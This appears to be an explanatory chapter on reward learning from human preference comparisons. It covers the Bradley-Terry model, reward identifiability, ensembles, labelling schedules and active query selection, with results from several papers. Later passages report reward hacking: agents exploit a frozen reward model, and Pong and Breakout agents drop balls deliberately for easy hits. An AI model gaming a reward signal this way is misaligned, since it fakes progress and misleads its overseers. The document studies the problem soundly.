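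Earlier work on the method had found this seemingly crude way of dividing the credit more robust than several more sophisticated ones. In simulated aircraft-handling tasks, Bewley and colleagues found the trees broadly competitive with neural networks, even though each tree had only about 20 groups and a person could read all of it.

If two kinds of step always occur equally often in a clip, comparisons cannot show which of them should be rewarded. For example, if the robot's torso dips once in every good stride, a reward for the dip fits the labels as well as a reward for the stride. Longer clips also make it harder to assign credit within a clip, although Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suspect a trade-off, because each comparison of longer clips covers more of the agent's behaviour.

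### Allowing for careless answers

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, mistakes almost disappear when one clip is much better than the other. Real labellers sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random:

$$P'(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.731 to 0.708. The loss is now 0.345 if the labeller prefers A and 1.231 if the labeller prefers B, so the correction makes little difference for a pair this close.

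The correction matters much more when the predicted difference is large. Suppose the predicted rewards for A sum to 10 more than those for B, and the labeller presses the key for B by accident. Without the correction, the loss is 10 and the gradient on each step is almost 1, so the mistake affects training far more than a correct answer, whose gradient is close to 0. With the correction, the predicted probability of choosing B never falls below 5%, so the loss is about 3. The gradient is below 0.001, so the mistake has almost no effect.

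The correction also stops mistakes from limiting how far apart the sums can be. If a labeller gets 5% of even the most obvious pairs wrong, the uncorrected formula fits best when the predicted probability is 95%, which means a difference of 2.94. The network then has to give every obvious pair about that difference, however much better one clip is. With the correction, the assumed random answers account for the mistakes, so the network can assign larger differences.

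However, the formula does not distinguish the labeller's errors from the network's, so a correct label also has very little effect on a network that confidently prefers the worse clip.

### Controlling the fit

A network can fit the labels it has seen without learning what the labeller wants. In their robotics experiments, Christiano and colleagues typically trained the reward model on 700 human comparisons, although it had more than 4,000 weights between its two 64-unit layers alone. They took several precautions against overfitting.

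Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network learned from its own random sample of the triples, drawn with replacement, so some triples could appear more than once and others not at all. The agent's reward was the average of the networks' outputs. One network may by chance give a high reward to behaviour that the labels barely cover, but the others are less likely to make the same mistake, so averaging reduces its effect. The disagreement between networks also gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which they used when choosing new pairs for people to compare.

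For each network, they also held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, and used it only for checking. A network that has memorised its training labels will have a much higher loss on the held-out ones. To limit memorisation, the program added an L2 penalty, which grows with the squares of the network's weights and so discourages large ones. The program adjusted the penalty's strength to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A higher ratio suggests that the network is memorising, and a lower one suggests that the penalty may be preventing it from learning as much as it could from the labels. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.

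The penalty also helps keep the rewards from growing indefinitely. Once a network ranks every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its rewards. In the earlier example, if the labeller prefers A, multiplying the rewards by 10 reduces the loss from 0.313 to about 0.00005 without changing which clip has the higher score.

Finally, Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. They normalised each network's rewards before averaging them, since otherwise a network whose rewards ranged from −10 to 10 would dominate one whose rewards ranged from −1 to 1. They also normalised the rewards before passing them to the agent, because settings such as the learning rate suit rewards of a particular size. The standard deviation was 1 on the robotics tasks and 0.05 on Atari, where that value let them keep the settings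 they used with the real reward.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, but it does move the predicted probabilities closer to or further from 50%. Some versions of the formula therefore include a temperature, a number that divides the difference between the two sums. A higher temperature represents a labeller who makes more mistakes, and doubling it has the same effect on the predictions as halving every reward. Adding the same number to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only in some tasks.

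### The missing constant

Adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the total reward of every n-step clip by nc. The difference in total reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so the preference between them does too. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot reveal the constant.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if every run has the same number of steps, because each run gains the same total. It can change the best policy if runs can end early. Knox and colleagues give the example of a simple grid in which the agent receives −1 for each step and the run ends when it reaches a goal. An agent three steps from the goal gets a return of −3 by going straight there and −100 by wandering for 100 steps. If the learned reward is higher by 2 at every step, going straight to the goal earns 3 and wandering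 earns 100. The best policy is then never to reach the goal, although both reward functions predict the same answers for any two equally long clips taken from before the end of a run.

One response is to make all runs the same length. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks. When a simulated robot fell over, the run continued with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. In Atari games, they hid the loss of a life and the end of the game from the agent. Their stated reason was that an ending gives away information about the task, but the change also means that adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect which behaviour earns the most. In the documentation for imitation, a software library for reward learning, the developers warn against tasks of variable length. Such tasks are common because ending a run once its outcome is clear tends to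 speed up ordinary reinforcement learning.

Normalising the rewards to an average of zero also fixes the constant, but only by convention. In the grid task, every step before the goal should have a negative reward. An average of zero does not require any step to have one, and the agent may find steps with positive rewards that it can repeat instead of finishing. Knox and colleagues point out that papers which fix the constant through normalisation or regularisation do not discuss what this assumes about the goal.

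Knox and colleagues instead fix the reward after the end of a run at zero and include some clips where the run ends partway through. Suppose each ordinary step has reward r. A three-step clip that reaches the goal on its first step has a total reward of r, because the remaining two steps are worth zero, while a clip that wanders for all three steps has a total of 3r. If labellers tend to prefer the clip that reaches the goal, r must be negative, so we can now tell from the comparison whether a longer run is better or worse.

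In the grid tasks, the standard formula did very badly without these clips, whether the preferences were simulated or human. However, the method assumes that people value the time after a task at zero, which the comparisons do not support. People may value that time differently, for example if the robot would then be free to do something else useful.

Bewley and colleagues similarly used their knowledge of each task to choose the sign of the rewards. In an aircraft-landing task, where the end of a run usually meant success, they made all the rewards negative so that the agent had no reason to prolong the flight. For two tasks with runs of fixed length, they chose positive rewards arbitrarily.

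### Rankings and magnitudes

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, perfectly accurate labels can reveal less than noisy ones. Knox and colleagues show this with an agent that makes one choice. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action leads with equal probability to a win or to a loss with a reward of −10, and the run then ends.

| Reward for winning | Ranking of outcomes | Expected reward of the gamble | Best action |
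|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Win, safe, loss | +0.5 | Take the gamble |
| 9 | Win, safe, loss | −0.5 | Play safe |

A labeller who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both cases, so a reward model that learns 9 when the true reward is 11 will fit every label and still train the agent to choose the wrong action.

The gamble fails in this way because each clip contains only one outcome. If the agent could gamble twice in the same run, a labeller could compare a clip containing one win and one loss with a clip of two safe choices. The safe clip's rewards sum to 0, while the mixed clip's sum to +1 if a win is worth 11 and −1 if it is worth 9, so even a perfectly accurate labeller would answer differently in the two cases. Comparisons involving clips that mix good and bad events therefore give some information about the size of rewards. This presumably helped Christiano and colleagues,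 whose simulated labeller always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

Accurate rankings can also mislead when nothing is random. In a variant of another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can leave a room directly, at a cost of 2, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each step costs 0.5 and worse if each costs 1.5. In both cases, a labeller comparing single steps will always rank a detour step above the direct exit.

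Under the Bradley-Terry formula, mistakes fill in the missing information because they become rarer as the difference between two clips grows. Rearranging the formula gives

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)}$$

If labellers choose A over B 731 times out of 1,000, A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. In the detour example, they would prefer the detour step to the direct exit 82% of the time if the step's penalty is 0.5, but only 62% of the time if it is 1.5. A perfect ranking would put the detour step first in both cases, so it could not distinguish them, but the frequency of the minority answer does.

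This source of information is weak in practice. In the gamble, under the formula, a labeller would choose the safe outcome over the win about once in 60,000 answers if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Ordinary mistakes would hide this difference, because with a 10% chance of a random answer the two rates become 5.00% and 5.01%.

A less decisive labeller would reveal more about the gaps between rewards. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the labeller would prefer a win of 1.1 to the safe outcome 75.0% of the time, and the safe outcome to the loss 73.1% of the time. The higher first percentage implies that the win is further above the safe outcome than the loss is below it, so the gamble is worth taking. But it would take about 4,000 answers on each pair to tell the two percentages apart with reasonable confidence.

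It also matters that the labeller's mistakes follow the assumed formula. A labeller who errs at the same rate on every pair gives no information about magnitudes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the Bradley-Terry formula is unusual in revealing magnitudes, which many other kinds of noise do not.

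A labeller could instead compare gambles, for example by saying whether a guaranteed safe outcome is better than an even chance of a win or a loss. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that consistent choices between gambles determine the relative sizes of the values. But a labeller normally compares two clips, each showing only one of the outcomes that were possible.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

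Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function would leave various kinds of data unchanged. If a change has no effect on any comparison, no amount of comparison data can show which of the two functions is the true reward. This ambiguity is harmless if both functions have the same best policy. Their analysis covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and assumes unlimited data.

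| Change to the reward function | Noisy comparisons of clips | Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Noiseless comparisons of clips | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Detectable | Detectable | Undetectable | Unchanged |
| Add potential-based rewards, with the same potential in every starting state | Detectable | Undetectable | Detectable | Unchanged |
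| Stretch or squeeze the rewards, keeping their order and leaving zero at zero | Detectable | Detectable | Depends on the task | May change |
| Change the reward for events that cannot happen | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable | Unchanged |

"Noisy" here means that the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Noisy comparisons of clips then fully determine the reward function, except for events that cannot happen in the task. They determine even the constant discussed earlier, because Skalse and colleagues allow clips of any length, including an empty clip, whose rewards sum to zero. Comparing a one-step clip with an empty one gives the sign and size of that step's reward. Real labellers are not asked to make such comparisons.

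Some of the potential-based rewards described in the previous section also become undetectable when people compare whole runs. These rewards change the discounted return of an endless run by −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. If every starting state has the same potential, the returns of all runs change by the same amount and no comparison is affected. Comparisons of whole runs also provide no information about rewards in states the agent can never reach, but those rewards don't affect what it does from its starting states.

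In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the same as giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ), so it leaves the best policy unchanged. If a run can end, the potential has to be zero in the final state. The extra reward on the last step then has to be c/(1 − γ), which is the discounted total of c for that step and all the steps that would have followed. Adding only c on the last step leaves out the share for those later steps, which can give the agent a reason not to finish.

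The gamble belongs in the row about stretching and squeezing because changing the reward for a win from 11 to 9 keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zero where it was. Noiseless comparisons cannot detect such changes in some tasks, including the single gamble. In other tasks, where clips combine many different events, they can rule out every change except multiplying all the rewards by the same number.

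Skalse and colleagues also give an exact condition for two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, to have the same best policies. There must be some way of assigning a number Ψ(s) to every state such that, for every action a,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality only for the actions that are best under $R_1$. The average is over the next state s′. Ψ(s) is the most return that the agent can expect from state s under the new reward. The best actions achieve exactly this amount and all other actions fall short of it, but the condition does not limit how far short they fall. Two reward functions can therefore have the same best policy while one treats a mistake as trivial and the other treats it as a disaster. This matters because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, and the two functions may then favour different imperfect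 ones. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to preserve the ranking of all policies.

A learned reward may also have to work in a new environment, for instance when engineers train a robot in simulation and then use it in the real world. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 in both states has the same average as a reward of 2 in the first and 0 in the second, so demonstrations in that environment cannot distinguish the two reward functions. If the first state becomes much more likely in the new environment, the functions give the action different average rewards. Noisy comparisons of clips avoid this problem because a labeller can judge each outcome separately. But they give no information about events that are possible in the real world and were impossible in the simulation.

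These results describe the most that a program could learn from comparisons if it had unlimited answers from labellers who followed the assumed formula exactly. With only a few hundred answers, many reward functions with different best policies may fit the answers almost equally well. The one the program learns depends partly on the network, the penalty on its weights and the clips the labellers happened to see.

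## Training the agent and the reward model together

Labellers compare clips of the agent's behaviour, which changes as the agent trains on the reward model. Labels on clips of a stumbling robot are of little use for scoring the robot once it can run. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons throughout training, so that the reward model also learned from the agent's newer behaviour.

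### Three processes at once

Their program runs the loop outlined earlier as three simultaneous processes. The first trains the agent. The second sends a labeller pairs of clips from the agent's latest trajectories, favouring pairs on which the networks in the ensemble disagree. The third refits the reward model to the labeller's answers and passes it back to the agent. None of them waits for the others, so the agent keeps training while the labeller decides.

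Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the reward function stays the same, but here it changes with each update to the reward model. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 to the step in which a robot lunges forward. Lunges end in a fall, so people's later labels favour other behaviour, and the updated model gives the same step −0.2. An off-policy algorithm, which stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, would still have the old reward of 0.8 stored for the lunge. An on-policy algorithm trains only on what the current policy has just done and then discards it, so outdated rewards don't build up.

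Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms for this reason. They used A2C for Atari games and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for robots. Both are policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely if it led to a higher return than expected and less likely if it led to a lower one.

They kept the standard settings for both algorithms except for TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. TRPO limits how far the policy can move in each update, which is normally enough to keep the agent trying different actions. But when the reward model changes, an agent that has already settled on a few actions may never discover that another action now earns more reward.

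### When the labels arrive

The agent needs a reasonable reward model from the start, but it also needs new labels later, when it reaches situations that no labeller has seen. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from clips of an untrained policy. On Atari, the first 500 did, and the program trained the reward model on them before the agent began to learn, so that the agent would not settle irreversibly on a bad policy. After that, the rate of labelling fell as training went on:

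$$\text{rate} \propto \frac{c}{T + c}$$

Here T is the number of training frames so far, and c is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. An Atari agent therefore received labels at half the initial rate after 5 million frames and at a tenth after 45 million. Human labellers followed this schedule only roughly, because they worked at uneven times.

On Atari, the program also kept only the latest 3,000 labels. Otherwise, a few new labels about unfamiliar behaviour would have had little weight among thousands of old ones.

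### Removing clues about the task

Christiano and colleagues wanted to show what an agent can learn from comparisons alone, so they removed other sources of information. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They also removed early endings, as described in the previous section. If a fall ended the run and the learned reward was positive on average, a robot would learn to balance even if no labeller had compared a fall with anything else.

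Hiding the endings can also make a task harder. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also hid them and found that this hurt the agent's performance in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface for air. The simulated labeller counted the end of a game as a small penalty, but the agent gained more than that by staying underwater and shooting enemies in the extra time, so it never learned to surface.

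### Results on simulated robots

The first experiments used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They included a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant", a robot arm that reaches for a target, and a pendulum on a cart. Labellers compared 1.5-second clips. Most were contractors who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithm and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For the hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to use height as a tie-breaker. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

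Christiano and colleagues trained one agent per task on 700 human comparisons. They trained other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a simulated labeller, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained agents directly on the true reward. They measured every agent by the true reward.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. The researchers told the contractors to judge the ant first on whether it stood upright, which gave the agent helpful guidance early in training. The built-in reward included a similar bonus, but it worked less well. The improvement therefore came partly from the researchers' own knowledge of the task.

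Agents trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave positive rewards to any behaviour that usually came before success, which makes a task easier to learn. In the published conference version, they add that small changes in the scale of the rewards, or the entropy bonus, might also explain the result.

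The results from human labels are less certain than the others. Each curve comes from a single run, whereas the simulated labels and the true reward each had five runs. One of the researchers labelled the clips for two of the eight tasks, the robot arm and the "cheetah", because time was short. On the hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the labelling schedule. An estimate such as "half as useful" could therefore change considerably if someone repeated the experiment.

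### Results on Atari games

Contractors made 5,500 comparisons of 1.7-second clips for each of seven Atari games. They first had to play the game for five minutes, because a short clip often doesn't show what a game is about. Across the robot and Atari experiments, human labelling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task.

The games were harder than the robot tasks. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 simulated labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained with simulated labels eventually came close, but more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout they never did, although they improved a great deal.

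Human labels usually performed as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the gap may be due to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, or bursts of labelling that covered only a narrow part of the game.

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours while avoiding enemies. The agent trained on human labels failed to complete the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

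In Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human labels outperformed A2C trained on the true reward. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes, so it rarely earns the points it needs to learn from. The human labellers preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing another, so the agent was rewarded for small steps towards overtaking.

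However, the advantage depended on the learning algorithm. Human labels brought the agent only to about the level that DQN, an off-policy algorithm, could reach from the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues later used an improved DQN with simulated labels, and it learned Enduro without any human guidance. They compared their scores with those of the 2017 agents:

| Game | A2C, 5,500 simulated labels | DQN, 6,800 simulated labels |
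|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Neither algorithm is better overall, so a low score can mean that the algorithm failed to maximise the learned reward, even when the labels and the reward model were good.

### Backflips and the cost of labels

The method is intended for tasks without a known reward function, and Christiano and colleagues used it to train three such behaviours. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other traffic for much of the run, although changes in the background confused it.

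No score existed for these behaviours, so the evidence consists of videos. The researchers gave all the feedback themselves. DeepMind (2017) announced the work with the claim that 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and gave backflips as an example. The experiments support this claim for some of the standard robot tasks, but no non-expert labelled the backflips.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, while 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would gain little. That holds when computing is cheap and anyone can judge the clips, but if the labels had to come from surgeons, each would cost more and reducing their number would save more money.

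### Removing parts of the method

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested which parts of its method mattered by removing or changing them one at a time. All of these tests used simulated labels. Each robot task used 700 labels, with results averaged over five runs, and each game used about 5,500, with results averaged over three.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect all labels at the start | Poor performance, sometimes with strange behaviour |
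| Choose pairs at random | Better than choosing by disagreement on some tasks |
| Use one network instead of three, with random pairs | Plotted without comment |
| Remove the penalty on the network's weights | Plotted without comment |
| Compare single steps instead of clips (robots only) | Many more comparisons needed for the same result |
| Fit exact scores instead of comparisons | Much worse on robots, mixed on Atari |

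The result for single steps partly reflects how much behaviour each comparison covers. A longer clip gave more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips also wasted human labellers' time, because people needed a moment to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length, and Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

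Collecting every label at the start of training caused some agents to fail at Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth and score when the opponent misses. These agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

An untrained Pong player misses almost every ball, so early clips show very few winning shots. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad but hardly anything about winning. This did no harm while the agent was missing, because the learned reward and the true reward both favoured hitting the ball. Once the agent could return every shot, the learned reward gave it no reason to do anything else.

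The problem in this test was that all the labels came from the behaviour of an untrained policy. The Atari agents had 5,000 labels, almost as many as usual, so the number of labels wasn't the cause. If labelling had continued, a labeller would soon have compared clips of endless rallies with clips in which the agent won a point, and would have preferred the latter. Labelling has to continue during training because the agent, as it improves, gets into situations where the old reward model is wrong.

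### Demonstrations and a frozen reward model

Labelling during training doesn't help if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to complete a long series of jumps and climbs before scoring any points. An agent that acts at random fails in nearly every clip, so the labeller has no reason to prefer one clip to another. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by giving the agent three to nine episodes of demonstrations per game, played by an expert game tester.

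The agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. In some experiments, the program generated extra labels by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. The researchers tested nine games with 1,133 to 6,800 simulated labels and ran each setting three times.

In Montezuma's Revenge and the detective game Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Combining demonstrations with comparisons also beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, where adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also generated labels from the demonstrations.

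The agents performed better than the demonstrator in Pong and Enduro. The paper calls this superhuman, but the demonstrator was weak at both games and lost at Pong by an average of 8 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored about 3,000, compared with the expert's 33,220.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when labelling stops by freezing the reward model from their most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. No game showed a significant improvement, even though the new agent had a finished reward model from the beginning. In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and the adventure game Hero, the new agent did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

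Part of the explanation is that the reward models timed rewards imprecisely. They generally matched the true score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. If a model gives reward slightly too early, for example, an agent might collect it by repeatedly approaching a target without reaching it. If labelling were still under way, the labeller would see clips of this behaviour, and their answers would lower its reward.

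Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. During normal training, they saw the real score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. They concluded that continued feedback effectively prevented reward hacking in Atari. Most of this evidence comes from experiments with a simulated labeller that knew the real score and answered after every 100,000 steps of training. People labelled new clips only about every six hours, or about every 1.2 million steps.

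Human labels also introduced errors. Contractors mislabelled 5 to 10% of pairs, which made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Labellers there also penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could gain by deliberately dropping a ball to get an easy hit on the next one. Continued labelling could not correct this, because the labellers still had the same preference.

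### Reusing old experience

On-policy algorithms cope with a changing reward by discarding experience, so the agent needs a great deal of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) used an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), and recalculated the reward for every stored step each time the reward model changed. The robot's earlier lunge would then have a reward of −0.2 instead of 0.8, with no extra work for the labeller. Ibarz and colleagues had already done something equivalent in Atari by recomputing rewards whenever the algorithm drew on stored steps.

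PEBBLE also changed what labellers saw at the beginning. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person can learn little from comparing one twitch with another. The agent therefore spent its first 10,000 steps exploring without any labels, using the reward

$$r(s) = \ln \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

where s is the current state and $s_k$ is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already stored. The reward is high when the agent is somewhere unlike the places it has been before. By the time labelling began, the clips showed a wider range of coherent movements.

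Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own version of the 2017 method, updated to use PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm. A simulated labeller answered according to the true reward, and they ran each experiment ten times. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched SAC trained on the true reward. The older method did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons. On a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards greatly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further.

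PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, but some of these needed far more comparisons. The number ranged from 2,500 to 50,000. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 50,000 comparisons would take between 42 and 69 hours.

The researchers labelled some further tasks themselves and taught the hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. The 2017 work had used 900, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier robot had to land upright and flip repeatedly. A walker had earned the maximum score under a hand-written reward while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

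### Whole segments and single steps

In all these systems, the reward model learns from whole segments, but the agent trains on the reward for each step. As the previous section explained, many ways of dividing the reward among the steps fit the same labels. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that this mismatch does considerable harm, because the agent relies on individual step rewards when training has checked only their sums.

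Their method avoids using the separate numbers. It learns an advantage function, which estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state, and adds up the advantages over a segment to get A(τ). It then trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those from better segments. Training maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} e^{A(\tau)/\lambda} \, \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

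where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action a in state s. Every action in a segment has the same weight. With λ = 1, the actions in a segment with a total advantage of 2 count about seven times as much as those in a segment with a total of 0. A larger λ makes the weights more equal.

To test the effect of the mismatch, Taranovic and colleagues compared this with a version that weighted each action by its own estimated advantage. They ran both versions on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using two kinds of network for the advantage function, and measured how often the trained robot succeeded.

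| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all the data equally | 46% | 57% |
| Weight single steps, simple network | 40% | 67% |
| Weight single steps, Transformer | 44% | 63% |
| Weight whole segments, simple network | 51% | 78% |
| Weight whole segments, Transformer | 52% | 78% |

With only 50 comparisons, weighting single steps was worse than ignoring the comparisons. In another test, the advantage function was fitted to 64-step segments, and the policy was then trained on shorter pieces. The success rate fell from 78% with 64 steps to 70% with 16 steps and 64% with 8 steps.

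The experiment's design favours weighting whole segments over single steps, because the recordings came from four policies of different skill and a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. The researchers acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if segments mixed good and bad actions. The main results also use simulated labels that follow the advantage-based model the method assumes. In a smaller test, ten people each made 50 comparisons on two tasks. The better version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time at opening a door, compared with 77% for the best alternative, but its lead at pressing a button was within the margin of error.

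PAWS also learns from a fixed set of recordings, while Christiano and colleagues' agent keeps producing new clips. Labels on those new clips could correct some errors in the single-step rewards, so the mismatch may do less harm to that agent. Taranovic and colleagues did not test this.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the mismatch within PEBBLE's loop of acting and refitting. Its reward model scores whole stretches of behaviour, each as long as the segments used in training, and the agent's reward at each step is the score of the most recent stretch. A bad move therefore keeps lowering the reward for several steps, even if everything after it is good.

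The system is designed mainly to avoid collecting human labels for each new task. It starts with 100 human comparisons on each of a few related tasks. While the agent learns the new task, the system generates labels for pairs of its clips by matching them with labelled pairs from the earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues report that in simulation it matches or exceeds PEBBLE-style training with labels computed from the true reward. They tested removing six parts of the system one at a time, but not the moving window, so its effect remains unknown.

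## Which comparisons to ask for, and who answers them

A thousand stored clips can form almost 500,000 pairs, but Christiano and colleagues trained a robot's reward model on only 700 answers, so it matters which pairs the labeller sees.

A pair of clips is useful to compare when the reward model cannot predict the labeller's answer but the labeller can give it easily. If the model already predicts with confidence that a walking robot is better than one lying on its back, asking the labeller adds little information. Asking also adds little when the labeller cannot tell the clips apart, because the answer is then close to a coin toss whatever the true reward is.

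### Disagreement between networks

Christiano and colleagues used their ensemble to look for such pairs. The program draws a large batch of random pairs, each network predicts how likely the labeller is to prefer one clip over the other, and the program sends the labeller the pairs on which the predictions vary most. A rule that needs less computation uses a single network and picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%. That rule can favour pairs of nearly identical clips, since 50% is the right prediction for them. The ensemble rule passes over these pairs when every network predicts 50%, because the predictions don't vary.

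In the 2017 tests, random pairs did better than this rule on some tasks. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparison-based learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found a clearer benefit on a simulated four-legged robot. PEBBLE earned higher returns with either uncertainty rule than with random pairs. Choosing pairs to cover the most varied behaviour was no better than random choice and took longer to compute. A simulated labeller that could declare ties declared more of them under the uncertainty rules, because those rules picked more pairs that were hard to separate, but the agents still learned more from the remaining answers.

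### Removing candidate rewards

Three networks are a small sample of the reward functions that could fit the labels. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, a program can track many candidate sets of weights and give each a probability. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that answer if that candidate were correct, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

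The method in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks the question whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the candidate reward functions, measured before the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This rule is called volume removal. The method also generates the clips for each question instead of selecting them from recordings. In a simulated driving task, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods without these two features.

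Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the rule. Suppose a robot is learning to fetch plates from a table and three reward functions are equally likely. One favours speed. The other two favour moving slowly and keeping well clear of obstacles, and differ only in whether it is worse to knock over a glass or to scrape the wall. The program can ask the labeller to compare a reach at 4.9 metres per second with one at 5.1, which is the paper's own example of a bad question. Or it can ask the labeller to compare a fast reach that passes close to a glass with a slow one that goes round it.

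| Question | Chance of choosing the first clip, under each candidate | Expected removal | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Fast and close, or slow and clear | 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.46 | 0.65 bits |

The expected removal is $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2$, where p is the chance, averaged over the candidates, that the labeller picks the first clip. It is highest when p is 50%, so volume removal selects the question about 4.9 and 5.1. But whichever clip the labeller picks, every candidate loses half its probability, and rescaling puts all three back at one third. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a pair of identical clips always gets the highest possible score under this rule. They argue that the rule worked in practice only because the search for clips usually stopped at some other pair, a local optimum.

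They proposed choosing the question with the highest expected information gain instead:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

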